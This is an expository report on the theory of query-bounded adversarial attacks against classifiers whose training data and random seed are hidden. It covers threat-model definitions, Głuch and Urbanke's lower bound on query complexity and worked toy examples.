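# Query-bounded attacks on classifiers whose training sample and random seed are hidden

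## Classifiers, decision boundaries and attacks by query

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or an e-mail, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Attackers can often get a wrong label by changing the input slightly, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how they do it and how to stop them. An attacker who has a copy of the program can inspect it, but one who can reach it only through a web service has to send inputs and read the replies. Each input together with its reply is one query. Queries may cost money or attract notice, and a query-bounded attack uses no more than a fixed number of them.

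The attacker knows what the classifier is for, what its data look like in general and which learning algorithm produced it, but not the training examples or the random choices made during training. The problem is to determine how many queries she needs to make up for what she doesn't know.

### Two classes in the plane

Real inputs have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the main ideas. In this example, the inputs are points on a sheet of paper ten units wide. Circles occupy a band between heights −2 and −1, and crosses occupy a band between heights 1 and 2. The true labelling, written h, labels every point below height 0 a circle and every point above it a cross, including points in the strip between the bands, where no data ever fall.

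A learning algorithm receives a few dozen of these points with their labels and produces a classifier f, which also labels every point of the sheet. Suppose its labels switch from circle to cross along a curve that winds from left to right through the empty strip. That curve is the decision boundary. A neural network usually computes one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the boundary between two classes i and j as the set of points where their scores are equal: f_i(x) = f_j(x).

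The classifier and the true labelling disagree wherever the curve departs from height 0. Suppose the curve sags to height −0.9 near horizontal position 3. The points between the sag and the zero line are circles by the true labelling, but the classifier labels them crosses. All such points form the error set, which Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, write as E(f) = {x : f(x) ≠ h(x)}. In the picture, the error set lies entirely inside the empty strip, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the data and no ordinary accuracy test would detect its errors.

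### Moving inputs into the error set

A circle at position 3 and height −1 sits just under the sag. Moving it up by 0.2 makes the classifier label it a cross, although its true label is still circle. Such a move is an adversarial perturbation, and the number ε (epsilon) limits its length. A perturbation function p moves every input x to a point p(x), with ‖p(x) − x‖ ≤ ε. Głuch and Urbanke measure length as straight-line distance; other work limits the largest change to any single pixel. With ε = 0.25, an attacker can cause the classifier to mislabel circles near position 3 at the top of their band, but a circle at height −2 is safe at every position.

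The flat picture understates the attacker's options, because on the sheet only a move up or down brings a point to the curve. Paiton and colleagues studied image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where each image has 3,072 coordinates. Starting from a test image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for fifty directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction. The changes became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction for an ordinarily trained network, and at about the twentieth for a network trained to resist perturbations. Paiton and colleagues had full access to the networks, so their result shows how close the boundary lies but not how many queries it takes to find it.

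### One task, many curves

A classifier's decision boundary depends on two random inputs to training. One is the sample S of m labelled points drawn from the data distribution D. The other is the random bits B that the learning algorithm uses, for example to set a network's initial weights and the order of the training data. The algorithm outputs the classifier f = ALG(S, B), so a different draw of S or B can give a different f.

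Suppose a second run on the same task yields a curve that is flat at position 3 and bulges up to height 0.9 at position 7. Both classifiers label all the data correctly. But the rule "push the circles near position 3 upwards", which defeats the first classifier, fails against the second, whose weak spot is among the crosses near position 7. An attacker who knows the task and the algorithm knows what sort of curve to expect, but not where this particular curve has its weak spot.

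Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how redrawing S changes a classifier's predictions on nine chemistry benchmarks. They trained a small network ten times, each time on a random resample of the same training pool, and compared all 45 pairs. Depending on the benchmark, two retrainings differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, yet they gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. On the largest benchmark, which has 4,658 training examples, the disagreement was still 15.2%. Two resamples share about 40% of the pool, so classifiers trained on entirely fresh samples might disagree more.

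These classifiers were wrong fairly often, which matters for the comparison. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as either one errs. In Prastalo and Jablonka's figures, disagreement was lower, roughly 50% to 80% of the error rate. Either way, two very accurate classifiers would give nearly the same labels on the data, which might suggest that keeping the training sample secret conceals little about a classifier.

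The attacker, however, works in the space around the data, where Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) compared networks in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* They trained each architecture several times on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds, then compared the labels at 2,500 points on each of 500 planes, each drawn through three randomly chosen images. Two runs of ResNet-18, a standard image network, agreed on 83.74% of the points, while the same network labelled 95.30% of test images correctly. Two classifiers that each err on 4.7% of the images can disagree on at most 9.4% of them, so a disagreement of 16% in the planes means that the runs differ more between the images than on them. Somepalli and colleagues stress the similarity, which is greater still for wide networks. An attacker can exploit the shared part of the boundary by training her own network, but she has to learn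 the rest from the target.

Changes to B alone can redirect training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network early in training, altered as little as a single weight in one copy, and continued training both with every other random factor identical. The two copies reliably diverged, but they did not when the same alteration was made later. The paper measured divergence mainly by the rise in training loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Two networks can be separated by such a rise and still assign much the same labels.

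*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a measurement closer to the attacker's interests. Le and Cao trained ten networks on handwritten digits, differing only in the seed. Their accuracy averaged 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For 100 test digits per network, they then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within ε changes the label. At ε = 0.007 it succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, but the standard deviation across the ten networks was 28.9 points. The verifier may account for some of that spread, since a proof counted only if it finished within five minutes. Even so, near-identical accuracy is clearly a poor guide to how networks label inputs near the data.

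### White box, black box and the scale between them

An attacker with white-box access has the full description of the classifier, which for a neural network means its architecture and weights. On the sheet, she knows the curve and can check whether the error set lies within ε of each circle and cross. An attacker with black-box access can only submit points and read the classifier's replies.

Many attackers fall between these two terms. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm but not the data or the parameters, though she may collect similar data herself. This is close to the attacker who lacks S and B. Biggio and Roli also rightly question claims that black-box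 attackers know nothing, since anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals. Query access is separate from knowledge, and Vassilev lists it among the attacker's capabilities in a presentation for the US standards institute NIST.

An attacker who knew the training sample S and the random seed B could rerun the training and get an exact copy of the classifier without any queries. This attacker knows neither, so queries are useful to her. Głuch and Urbanke treat black-box and white-box access as the two ends of one scale, indexed by the number of queries q. At q = 0, she trains her own classifier, finds its weak spots and hopes that the target shares them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) classes this as a transfer-based attack and notes that it requires no interaction with the target. Each query then gives her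 the target's label for one point. As q grows without limit, the labelled points trace the decision boundary and she approaches white-box knowledge.

### Choosing queries and reading replies

How much she learns from a query depends partly on when she chooses it. Suppose she wants the height of the curve at position 3 and knows that the curve crosses the strip there exactly once, between −1 and 1. If her queries are fixed, meaning that she picks them all before the first reply, she can do no better than space them evenly. Seven queries then confine the crossing to an interval of length 2/8 = 0.25. If her queries are adaptive, meaning that each can depend on earlier replies, she can query the midpoint of the remaining interval each time. Each query then halves the interval, and seven reduce it to a length of 2/2⁷, or about 0.016.

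Her queries have located the boundary only at position 3. How much she can infer from this about position 7 depends on the learning algorithm. If it produces only straight lines, one more search at a different position gives her the whole boundary. If the curve can bend in one place independently of every other, she has to keep searching.

The replies in this example are only labels. Some services also return scores, such as "70% circle", which vary even far from the boundary. The attacker can make small changes to an input in several directions and move in one that lowers the score of the correct class. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes attacks that estimate a slope in this way, and others that try random changes and keep the ones that help. With labels only, the attacker learns nothing from a small change unless it crosses the boundary,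 so she has to find the boundary first and then search along it.

According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), strong score-based attacks can succeed with dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) puts the label-only figure at up to tens of thousands, most of them very similar to one another, and a defender can look for that similarity. Such counts usually refer to attacks on one input at a time. Głuch and Urbanke instead analyse attacks that seek a perturbation function that works across the whole distribution, with label-only replies and queries that may be adaptive.

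### From spam filters to counting queries

Biggio and Roli date the study of attacks on classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Lowd and Meek's attackers already worked by probing the filter. In practice, spammers misspelled incriminating words and padded their messages with innocent ones, and in 2005 they began to put the text inside images. Filter makers responded with text recognition and signatures of known spam images, and the spammers then added random noise to the images.

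The early literature set no strict limit, ε, on how much an attacker could change an input. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that this literature might let her alter every character of an e-mail, whereas later work would allow her to alter only a few. Attacks that use small changes became famous in 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes could fool deep networks for object recognition. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on labels obtained from a target and used it to build attacks on that target. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues designed attacks for a limited query budget. Spam filters, now often deep networks, remain a target, as *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes.

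Theorists began counting queries later. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, observed that theorists had mostly asked whether adversarial examples exist, while a practical attacker has to find them. They defined an adversary's query complexity as a function of the number of inputs she must attack, and their perfect adversary finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. Głuch and Urbanke (ICML 2021) relaxed that requirement and asked for the smallest number of queries with which some attacker who knows neither S nor B can reliably do at least half the damage possible with white-box access.

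## The formal threat model

Głuch and Urbanke build their threat model in five definitions. The task T has a data distribution D, a true labelling h and two classes, −1 and +1. It is separable, meaning that the classes do not overlap.

### Risk and adversarial risk

The risk of a classifier f (Definition 1) is the probability that it mislabels a random input X from D:

R(f) = P[f(X) ≠ h(X)].

Both classifiers on the sheet of paper had a risk of 0, because all their errors lay in the empty strip. Adversarial risk (Definition 2) brings in an attacker who may move each input by up to ε:

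AR(f, ε) = P[f(X + γ) ≠ h(X) for some γ with ‖γ‖ ≤ ε].

The best move γ can differ from input to input. An attacker who knows f completely can find one wherever it exists, so AR(f, ε) is the most damage that anyone can do. It is the white-box optimum. The same definition also scores a single perturbation function p, which commits to one move per input:

AR(f, p) = P[f(p(X)) ≠ h(X)].

Suppose the data on the sheet are spread evenly over the two bands, and the sag in the first classifier's curve is a flat-bottomed dip one unit wide with its floor at height −0.9. With ε = 0.25, the circles that can reach the dip fill an area of about 0.2, out of 20 for both bands together, so the adversarial risk is about 1%, although the risk is 0. A rule that moves every circle straight up by 0.25 and every cross straight down by 0.25 has an adversarial risk of 0.75%, about three quarters of the optimum. It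 moves the circles within reach directly beneath the dip into the error set but misses those to either side, which would have to move diagonally.

The formulas compare the classifier's label at the new position with the true label at the old one. Głuch and Urbanke's proofs instead use whether the moved point lies in the error set, which means comparing both labels at the new position. The two versions agree as long as ε is too small to carry an input across the true boundary. With ε = 1.5, a circle at height −1 could move to height 0.5, where the true label is cross. A classifier that labels it a cross there is right, but the formula would count the move as a successful attack. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that researchers evaluating such attacks assume that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

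### An attacker who delivers a rule

A q-bounded adversary with parameter ε (Definition 3) is a deterministic procedure that makes at most q queries and then outputs a perturbation function. Each query reveals whether f(x) = 1 at a chosen point x, which can lie anywhere in the space, including where no data fall. The queries may be adaptive. Requiring the adversary to be deterministic does not weaken it, because a randomized attacker is a mixture of deterministic attackers, at least one of which succeeds at least as often as the mixture.

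The attacker must produce a rule that gives a move for every possible input, including inputs she has never seen. This is more demanding than producing a single altered image. Once she has produced the rule, she has no further access to the classifier, so she can't test a move on a new input and correct it if it fails.

Głuch and Urbanke took this arrangement from the substitute-network attack of Papernot and colleagues, in which the attacker no longer needed the target after training her substitute. The substitute implicitly defines the rule, because the attacker changes each input in whatever way fools the substitute and hopes that the change fools the target too.

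### Query complexity

Definition 4 concerns a learning algorithm without randomness, so that f = ALG(S). The query complexity QC(ALG, T, m, ε) is the smallest q for which some q-bounded adversary A satisfies

P[AR(f, A(f)) ≥ ½ · AR(f, ε)] ≥ 0.99,

where A(f) is the rule she outputs after querying f, and the probability is over the training sample S. Out of a hundred classifiers trained on fresh samples, she may fail against one on average. The cap on queries, however, holds every time, so she cannot spend more on a difficult classifier and make up for it on an easy one.

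Her target is half of each classifier's optimum. Against the classifier with the dip, whose optimum is 1%, she only has to reach 0.5%. If a classifier has no errors within reach, its optimum is 0 and any rule meets the target, so a query complexity of 0 can describe a classifier that is either trivial or impossible to attack. Głuch and Urbanke point out such a degenerate case. They also consider it equally valid to count the queries needed to attack one given input, or to set the target as an absolute level of adversarial risk.

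Definition 5 is the general version. The algorithm may now use random bits B, so f = ALG(S, B). The attacker must reach a share α of the optimum, and she may fail with probability κ over S and B together:

P[AR(f, A(f)) ≥ α · AR(f, ε)] ≥ 1 − κ.

α is the approximation constant and κ is the error probability. Definition 4 is the case with α = 1/2, κ = 0.01 and no B. A higher α or a lower κ can only increase the query complexity.

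The published Definition 5 has ">" in place of the first "≥". This would make α = 1 unattainable, since no attacker can exceed the white-box optimum, and would conflict with Definition 4, which has "≥". The sensible reading of every threshold is "at least".

### What the attacker knows and what she lacks

The definitions imply what the attacker knows by the order in which they fix things. They first fix the task, the algorithm, the sample size and ε, and the attacker can be any procedure that suits these choices. S and B take their random values afterwards. In effect, the attacker knows everything fixed in the first step but not the values of S and B.

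| Item | Attacker's position | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution D | Known exactly | She can tell which inputs are common enough to be worth attacking |
| True labelling h | Known at every point | She can tell from a reply whether the classifier is wrong there |
| Algorithm ALG and sample size m | Known | She can work out how likely each possible classifier is |
| Computation | Unlimited | She can find the best rule for any set of replies |
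| Training sample S | Hidden | With B, it would give her the classifier |
| Learner randomness B | Hidden | With S, it would give her the classifier |
| Classifier f = ALG(S, B) | Labels at up to q points | This is her only source on S and B |

An attacker who knew S and B could rerun the training to obtain h. For each input x, she could then search the ball of radius ε around x for a point whose label differs from h(x), and her rule would map x to that point. This rule reaches the full white-box optimum without any queries. If the algorithm uses no randomness, she needs only S. If S and B were not hidden, every learning algorithm would therefore have a query complexity of 0, and the measure could not be used to compare them.

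Hiding S and B does not guarantee a high query complexity, though, because it protects a classifier only to the extent that different draws require different rules. If every training run leaves dips or bulges of the same shape, well apart from one another and at unpredictable positions, the earlier rule that moves circles up and crosses down reaches about three quarters of the optimum against every resulting classifier, without using S, B or any queries. The query complexity of this task at α = 1/2 is therefore 0. The attacker would have to find the dips only if α were close to 1.

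### Eight spots

They do call for different rules in the following task. All the inputs are circles, and the same eight spots lie within distance ε of every input. The true label of each spot is also circle. Training always produces a classifier that mislabels exactly one spot as a cross and is right everywhere else. S and B determine which spot is mislabelled, and all eight are equally likely. Querying a spot shows whether it is the mislabelled one. If it isn't, the spots not yet queried remain equally likely. The white-box optimum is 1 because the mislabelled spot is within ε of every input.

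An attacker who knows S and B computes which spot is bad and sends every input there. She needs 0 queries.

An attacker who lacks the training sample and seed has to test the spots one at a time. If she finds the bad one, she sends every input to it. If six queries don't find it, two spots remain. Her rule may treat different inputs differently, so rather than gamble on one spot, she can send half the inputs to each, for instance by checking whether an input's first coordinate lies below the median. Half the inputs then land on the bad spot, whichever it is, so six queries guarantee at least half the optimum.

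Five queries are too few. With five, she finds the bad spot with probability 5/8. If she misses it, three spots remain, and she can send half the inputs to each of only two, so she succeeds with probability 2/3. Her total chance of success is 5/8 + 3/8 × 2/3 = 7/8, well short of 0.99.

The same calculation works for other thresholds. If she needs a share α of the optimum, she can cover k spots at once, where k is 1/α rounded down. After q queries, her chance of success is (q + k)/8, capped at 1.

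| Share of the optimum (α) | Required chance of success (1 − κ) | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.99 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 7 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker needs seven queries to reach the full optimum, since if seven spots are sound, the eighth must be bad. Two queries are enough if she only has to succeed half the time. The last row requires no queries, because spreading the inputs evenly over the eight spots always puts an eighth of them on the bad one. The counts also depend on how the thresholds are read. If "half the optimum" meant strictly more than half, splitting the inputs between two spots would no longer qualify, and the first row would change from 6 to 7.

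### The perfect adversary

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner define the attacker more strictly in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*. She receives a finite set of n inputs and can query a classifier from a known class, such as all classifiers with a straight-line boundary. An adversarial point for an input is a point within the permitted distance that the classifier labels differently from the input. She must return an adversarial point for every input in the set that has one, and every point she returns must be adversarial for some input in the set. She is a perfect adversary if she succeeds for every set of inputs and every classifier in the class.

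A perfect adversary counts as efficient if the number of queries she needs grows only linearly with n. She does not need the true labelling, because an adversarial point is defined as one where the classifier's label changes. She must succeed against every classifier in the class, including those that training would almost never produce, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's definition lets the attacker fail against 1% of the classifiers that training produces.

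With the eight spots, she needs seven queries, however many inputs she receives. After six unsuccessful queries, two spots remain, and returning both would break the rule against guesses. In this example, her task is as hard as reaching the full optimum at α = 1.

Straight-line boundaries show how much the two notions can differ. Suppose the permitted moves from an input fill a disc. A line can cut an arbitrarily thin sliver off the disc in any direction, and the adversarial points are those in the sliver. With q queries that each return one of two labels, the attacker can see at most 2^q different sequences of replies, so she can give at most 2^q different answers. But any number of non-overlapping slivers can fit in the disc if they are thin enough, and each requires a different answer, so no fixed number of queries can make her perfect. An attacker who only has to reach half the optimum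 can ignore the slivers whenever few inputs depend on them.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner used their definition for a different purpose. They proved that, under certain conditions on the class and the data, a learner can obtain a robust classifier from relatively few examples if there is an efficient perfect adversary who queries only within the permitted distance of her inputs. They also related the adversary's queries to those of an outside party who certifies a classifier's robustness. They left open, among other questions, what happens with imperfect adversaries, and Głuch and Urbanke's attacker is imperfect.

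### Other schemes of attacker knowledge

Several general schemes describe what an attacker knows, and the q-bounded adversary fits each of them imperfectly. In Biggio and Roli's scheme, the closest match is the gray-box attacker, who collects similar data, may get the target to label them, and trains a surrogate classifier to estimate the target's parameters. The q-bounded adversary knows more, since she has the exact distribution and can generate as much data as she likes. The randomness B is not one of the scheme's four components of knowledge, but its effects are included in the trained parameters.

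The FAIL model of Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, also covers attackers who tamper with training data. Its name stands for the features the attacker can read, the algorithm she knows, the training instances she holds and her leverage, meaning the features she can change. A limit on queries is a budget constraint separate from these four dimensions. In these terms, the q-bounded adversary can read and change every feature, knows the algorithm but not its trained parameters, and holds none of the target's training instances.

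Two of the FAIL dimensions cover situations that Głuch and Urbanke's definitions leave out. First, an attacker may hold part of the training sample, whereas the adversary in those definitions has none of it. Second, the attacker may be unable to change some features, which a limit on the length of a perturbation does not capture. Suciu and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. Some of its features come from vulnerability databases that the attacker cannot edit.

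In their survey, Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each reply contains, how closely the attacker's data match the target's, and whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. The q-bounded adversary can query, receives only labels, and has plenty of data from the right distribution. Only two attacks in the survey fall into this category, while about twenty label-only attacks use no auxiliary data. Experimenters have thus concentrated on attackers who know much less than the q-bounded adversary. One label-only attack in the survey does produce a similar output to that adversary's. It uses the target's replies to improve a universal perturbation, the simplest kind of perturbation function, which adds the same change to every input.

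*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge or none. Attackers in between are gray-box, including those who have data distributed identically to the training data. By this standard the q-bounded adversary is a gray-box attacker, although Głuch and Urbanke describe her access as black-box. They use the term for what she can do with the classifier, whereas NIST uses it mainly for what she knows about it.

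The white-box end of the scale also differs. NIST classifies an attacker who has the model and its parameters, but not its training data, as gray-box. In Głuch and Urbanke's threat model, this attacker has already reached the white-box optimum, because the training sample doesn't help someone who already has the classifier.

### Whether the attacker knows too much

No real attacker knows the data distribution exactly or the true label of every point in the space. Suya and colleagues expect attackers to find plenty of somewhat similar data on the internet, but think they are unlikely to be able to sample from the target's private training distribution. Attackers may not know the features either. According to Suciu and colleagues, security firms often keep features secret rather than algorithms, and a commercial malware detector may use undisclosed features such as a program's reputation score.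 They argue that tests which overestimate the attacker give an inaccurate picture of the threat, and they found that an existing evasion attack became less effective when they restricted the attacker's knowledge along the FAIL dimensions.

Researchers nevertheless often assume a well-informed attacker who knows at least the learning algorithm and the features, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes. Głuch and Urbanke assume she knows much more, but mainly to prove lower bounds, for which the assumption is harmless. A lower bound of q means that no attacker in the model succeeds with fewer than q queries. If someone who knew less could succeed with fewer, the attacker in the model could ignore her additional knowledge and copy that strategy, which would contradict the bound. Assuming that she knows more therefore makes the lower bound stronger.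 Assuming unlimited computation also strengthens it, because the bound then holds however fast computers become.

Query complexity is defined by the best possible adversary, so extra information can never raise it. Experiments test particular attacks, which may fail to exploit that information. For example, Suya and colleagues adapted a strong attack to a setting in which the target returns the score of its top label. The adapted attack beat the previous best for that setting but did worse than an existing attack that used only labels.

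Vassilev and colleagues observe that the learning algorithms widely used in modern AI systems have no information-theoretic security proofs, by which they mean formal proofs like those that support much of modern cryptography. A lower bound on query complexity would fill this gap, since it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computation. However, Głuch and Urbanke's specific examples use synthetic tasks.

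The objection holds for upper bounds. A query complexity of 7 means that some attacker with all this knowledge succeeds with seven queries. An attacker who has to estimate the distribution and the true labels from her own data may need thousands. A low query complexity therefore doesn't show that a classifier is easy to attack in practice, and a defender who rejected a learning algorithm for that reason alone might be rejecting one whose classifiers real attackers would find hard to attack.

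The model gives the attacker less than some real attackers have. Many services return scores for the most likely labels, which Suya and colleagues consider the most likely situation in attacks on deployed classifiers, and a bound for label-only replies does not apply there. The model also excludes an attacker who has obtained part of the training sample, and one who keeps her access and tests each altered input before using it. How secret S and B are in practice is an empirical question.

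The thresholds are a further restriction, because an attacker may be content with a success rate far below 99%. With the eight spots, the query complexity at the standard thresholds is 6, but an attacker who makes no queries, picks two spots at random and sends half the inputs to each still reaches half the optimum with probability 1/4.

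## The general lower bound on the number of queries

With eight spots, the attacker's options are few enough to work through by hand, but nobody can list all the possible classifiers or attacks for a realistic learning algorithm. Theorem 1 of Głuch and Urbanke gives a lower bound on the number of queries without such a list. The bound depends mainly on how often the attacker could succeed without making any queries.

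Suppose she must commit to a perturbation function p before training starts. S and B then take their values, and p either does at least half the damage possible against the resulting classifier f or falls short. Let s be the best chance of success that any such blind choice offers:

s = sup_p P[AR(f, p) ≥ ½ · AR(f, ε)].

The probability is over S and B, AR(f, p) counts the inputs that p moves into the error set, and "sup" means the highest value that any p reaches or approaches. Theorem 1 is then

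QC(ALG, T, m, ε, ½, κ) ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s).

If the best blind choice succeeds one time in a thousand (s = 0.001) and κ = 0.01, the right-hand side is log₂ 990, or about 9.95, so the attacker needs at least 10 queries. Halving s raises this lower bound by one query. Changing the approximation constant α affects only the threshold in the definition of s. The theorem also covers training samples whose examples depend on one another or whose size is random.

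### Counting the leaves of an attack

The attacker is deterministic, so her first query is always the same point, and each later query depends only on the yes-or-no replies so far. Her strategy is therefore a binary tree. Each internal node holds a query, and each leaf holds the perturbation function she outputs after the replies leading there. She makes at most q queries, so the tree has at most 2^q leaves.

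*Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, by Boreale and Pampaloni, represents adaptive attacks on secrets as trees in the same way. It shows that an attacker who fixes her queries in advance can match an adaptive one if she multiplies the number of queries by at most the number of different queries available. That factor sets no useful limit here because a classifier accepts infinitely many different queries, but the tree does set one. An attacker who submits every point in the tree at once makes at most 2^q − 1 queries and learns everything that the adaptive attacker would have learned. In the earlier search for the curve at one position, seven adaptive queries gave the same information as 127 evenly spaced ones.

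The function at each leaf is fixed before training, just like a blind choice. For a given leaf, consider the training runs in which the replies lead there and its function does enough damage. Their probability can't exceed the probability that this function does enough damage at all, which is at most s. Adding up the leaves gives

P[success] ≤ 2^q · s.

A successful attacker needs this probability to be at least 1 − κ. So 2^q ≥ (1 − κ)/s, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

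The proof uses only the number of possible sequences of replies, not the content of the queries. It holds for every learning algorithm, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power, and the bound is correct in the extreme cases. If s exceeds 1 − κ, some blind choice is good enough, and the bound is negative. If training mislabels a single point that could lie anywhere in a continuous region, no blind choice has a positive chance of success, and no number of queries is enough.

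### The entropy argument

Głuch and Urbanke prove the theorem differently, using entropy. The entropy of a random quantity W is H(W) = Σ P[W = i] · log₂(1/P[W = i]), measured in bits. Identifying W with yes-no questions takes at least H(W) questions on average.

Let W be the leaf where the attacker ends up, counting only the training runs in which she succeeds. These runs have total probability at least 1 − κ, and those ending at any one leaf have total probability at most s. Given success, each leaf therefore has probability at most s/(1 − κ). If no value of W has probability above w, its entropy is at least log₂(1/w), so H(W) ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s). The attacker's queries identify the leaf, so she must make at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries.

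The two proofs give the same bound, but the entropy proof also bounds the average number of queries. Even if the attacker could spend more queries on difficult classifiers and fewer on easy ones, her successful attacks would still take at least log₂((1 − κ)/s) queries on average.

The leaf determines the perturbation function the attacker outputs, and this proof uses the entropy of the leaf, not that of the decision boundary.

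Theorem 1 also follows a pattern from quantitative information flow, the study of how much a system's outputs reveal about a secret. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) describes an attacker's aim by a gain function, which gives each guess a value between 0 and 1 depending on the secret. It uses an earlier result, the Miracle Theorem, which limits the factor by which seeing the output can increase the attacker's best expected gain, whatever her gain function and prior beliefs. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends this framework to attackers who interact with a system. If the replies are deterministic, the limit is the largest number of different outputs that any one strategy can produce. Let the secret be S and B, let the guess be a perturbation function, and let the gain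 be 1 if the function reaches the target and 0 otherwise. With q yes-no replies the limit is 2^q, which gives Theorem 1. Much of this theory assumes finite sets of secrets and guesses, but the tree proof doesn't.

In this form, the theorem means that each query can at most double the attacker's chance of success. A small chance can double many times and stay small. Alvim and colleagues point out that an increase from 2^−1000 to 2^−700 might well count as negligible. The doubling also means that lowering the attacker's target success rate from 99% to 0.1% reduces the bound by only about ten queries.

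### Replies with more than two values

If each reply can take K different values, every branching point has K branches. The tree then has up to K^q leaves, and the bound becomes

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s) / log₂ K.

Suppose the lower bound is 19 queries when the service answers only yes or no. If the service instead returns one of ten labels, we divide the bound by log₂ 10, or about 3.32, and round up to get 6. If it returns a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, the divisor is about 6.66 and the bound is 3. With a 32-bit score, the divisor can be as high as 32, in which case the theorem guarantees only that the attack needs at least one query.

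Those losses weaken the guarantee, but actual attacks may not speed up by the same factor. For example, a ten-class classifier may return only two of its labels near the inputs under attack, in which case the other eight give the attacker no information. Mestel's version handles this case better because it counts only the outputs that can occur under the attacker's strategy.

### Boundary entropy as a rule of thumb

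Głuch and Urbanke draw a rule of thumb from their results: "The higher the entropy of decision boundary the better". They consider it intuitively clear that an attacker must know the boundary approximately to succeed. Two examples constructed for this report test the rule from opposite sides.

In the first example, the inputs are divided evenly among 1,000 cells that are far apart. Each cell has one known spot that is within ε of all the cell's inputs and more than ε from all other inputs. After training, the classifier mislabels each spot with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and labels everything else correctly. The boundary has an entropy of 1,000 bits, and reconstructing it would take 1,000 queries.

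The attacker can move every input to the spot in its cell without reconstructing the classifier. If the classifier mislabels the spot, every input in the cell ends up in the error set. If it labels the spot correctly, no attacker could have moved any of those inputs into the error set. This rule therefore achieves the white-box optimum against all 2^1000 possible classifiers without any queries. Here s = 1, so Theorem 1 correctly gives no positive bound.

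The attacker is very uncertain about the boundary, but she knows where to push each input. If each cell instead has two spots and the coin decides which one the classifier mislabels, the entropy is still 1,000 bits, but she no longer knows where to push. At α = ½ she can still succeed without queries by sending half of each cell's inputs to each spot. At α = ¾, any choice made without queries has a chance below 2^−188.7 of doing enough damage, so Theorem 1 requires at least 189 queries, though she actually needs 500. She queries one spot in each of 500 cells to learn where to send their inputs, and splits the inputs in each of the other 500 cells evenly between the two spots.

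The second example enlarges the earlier set of eight spots to 2^20, or 1,048,576, of which the classifier again mislabels exactly one. The boundary has an entropy of only 20 bits. At α = ½ the best blind choice sends half the inputs to each of two spots, so s = 2/2^20 = 2^−19. With κ = 0.01, Theorem 1 gives

q ≥ log₂(0.99 · 2^19) ≈ 18.99,

which rounds up to 19 queries. By the same count as for eight spots, her actual chance of success after q queries is (q + 2)/2^20, which reaches 0.99 only at 1,038,089 queries. The bound is too low by a factor of more than 50,000.

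The gap comes from the step that counts 2^q leaves. A query doubles the attacker's chances only if both replies are about equally likely, and here the reply is almost always that the spot is fine. The replies can form only q + 1 sequences, because once the attacker finds the bad spot, she can predict every later reply.

A small change to the task closes the gap. Suppose we number the spots in binary and add 19 points that no input can reach, where the classifier's label at each point reveals a different one of the first 19 digits of the bad spot's number. Nineteen queries now narrow the search to two spots, and sending half the inputs to each achieves half the optimum. The boundary entropy is still 20 bits and s is still 2^−19, but the query complexity drops from about 1.04 million to 19. No formula that uses only s could distinguish the two tasks, so improving on Theorem 1 requires examining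 how much a single label can reveal about where to push the inputs.

Entropy can also mislead because it is an average. Mestel recounts Smith's example of a system that reveals the whole secret one time in eight. Even so, the system appears largely secure because seven eighths of the entropy remains. Similarly, a learning algorithm could mislabel the same known spot in one run out of eight and otherwise choose a spot to mislabel at random from 2^1000. Its boundary entropy would exceed 875 bits, but a blind attacker would succeed an eighth of the time by choosing the known spot.

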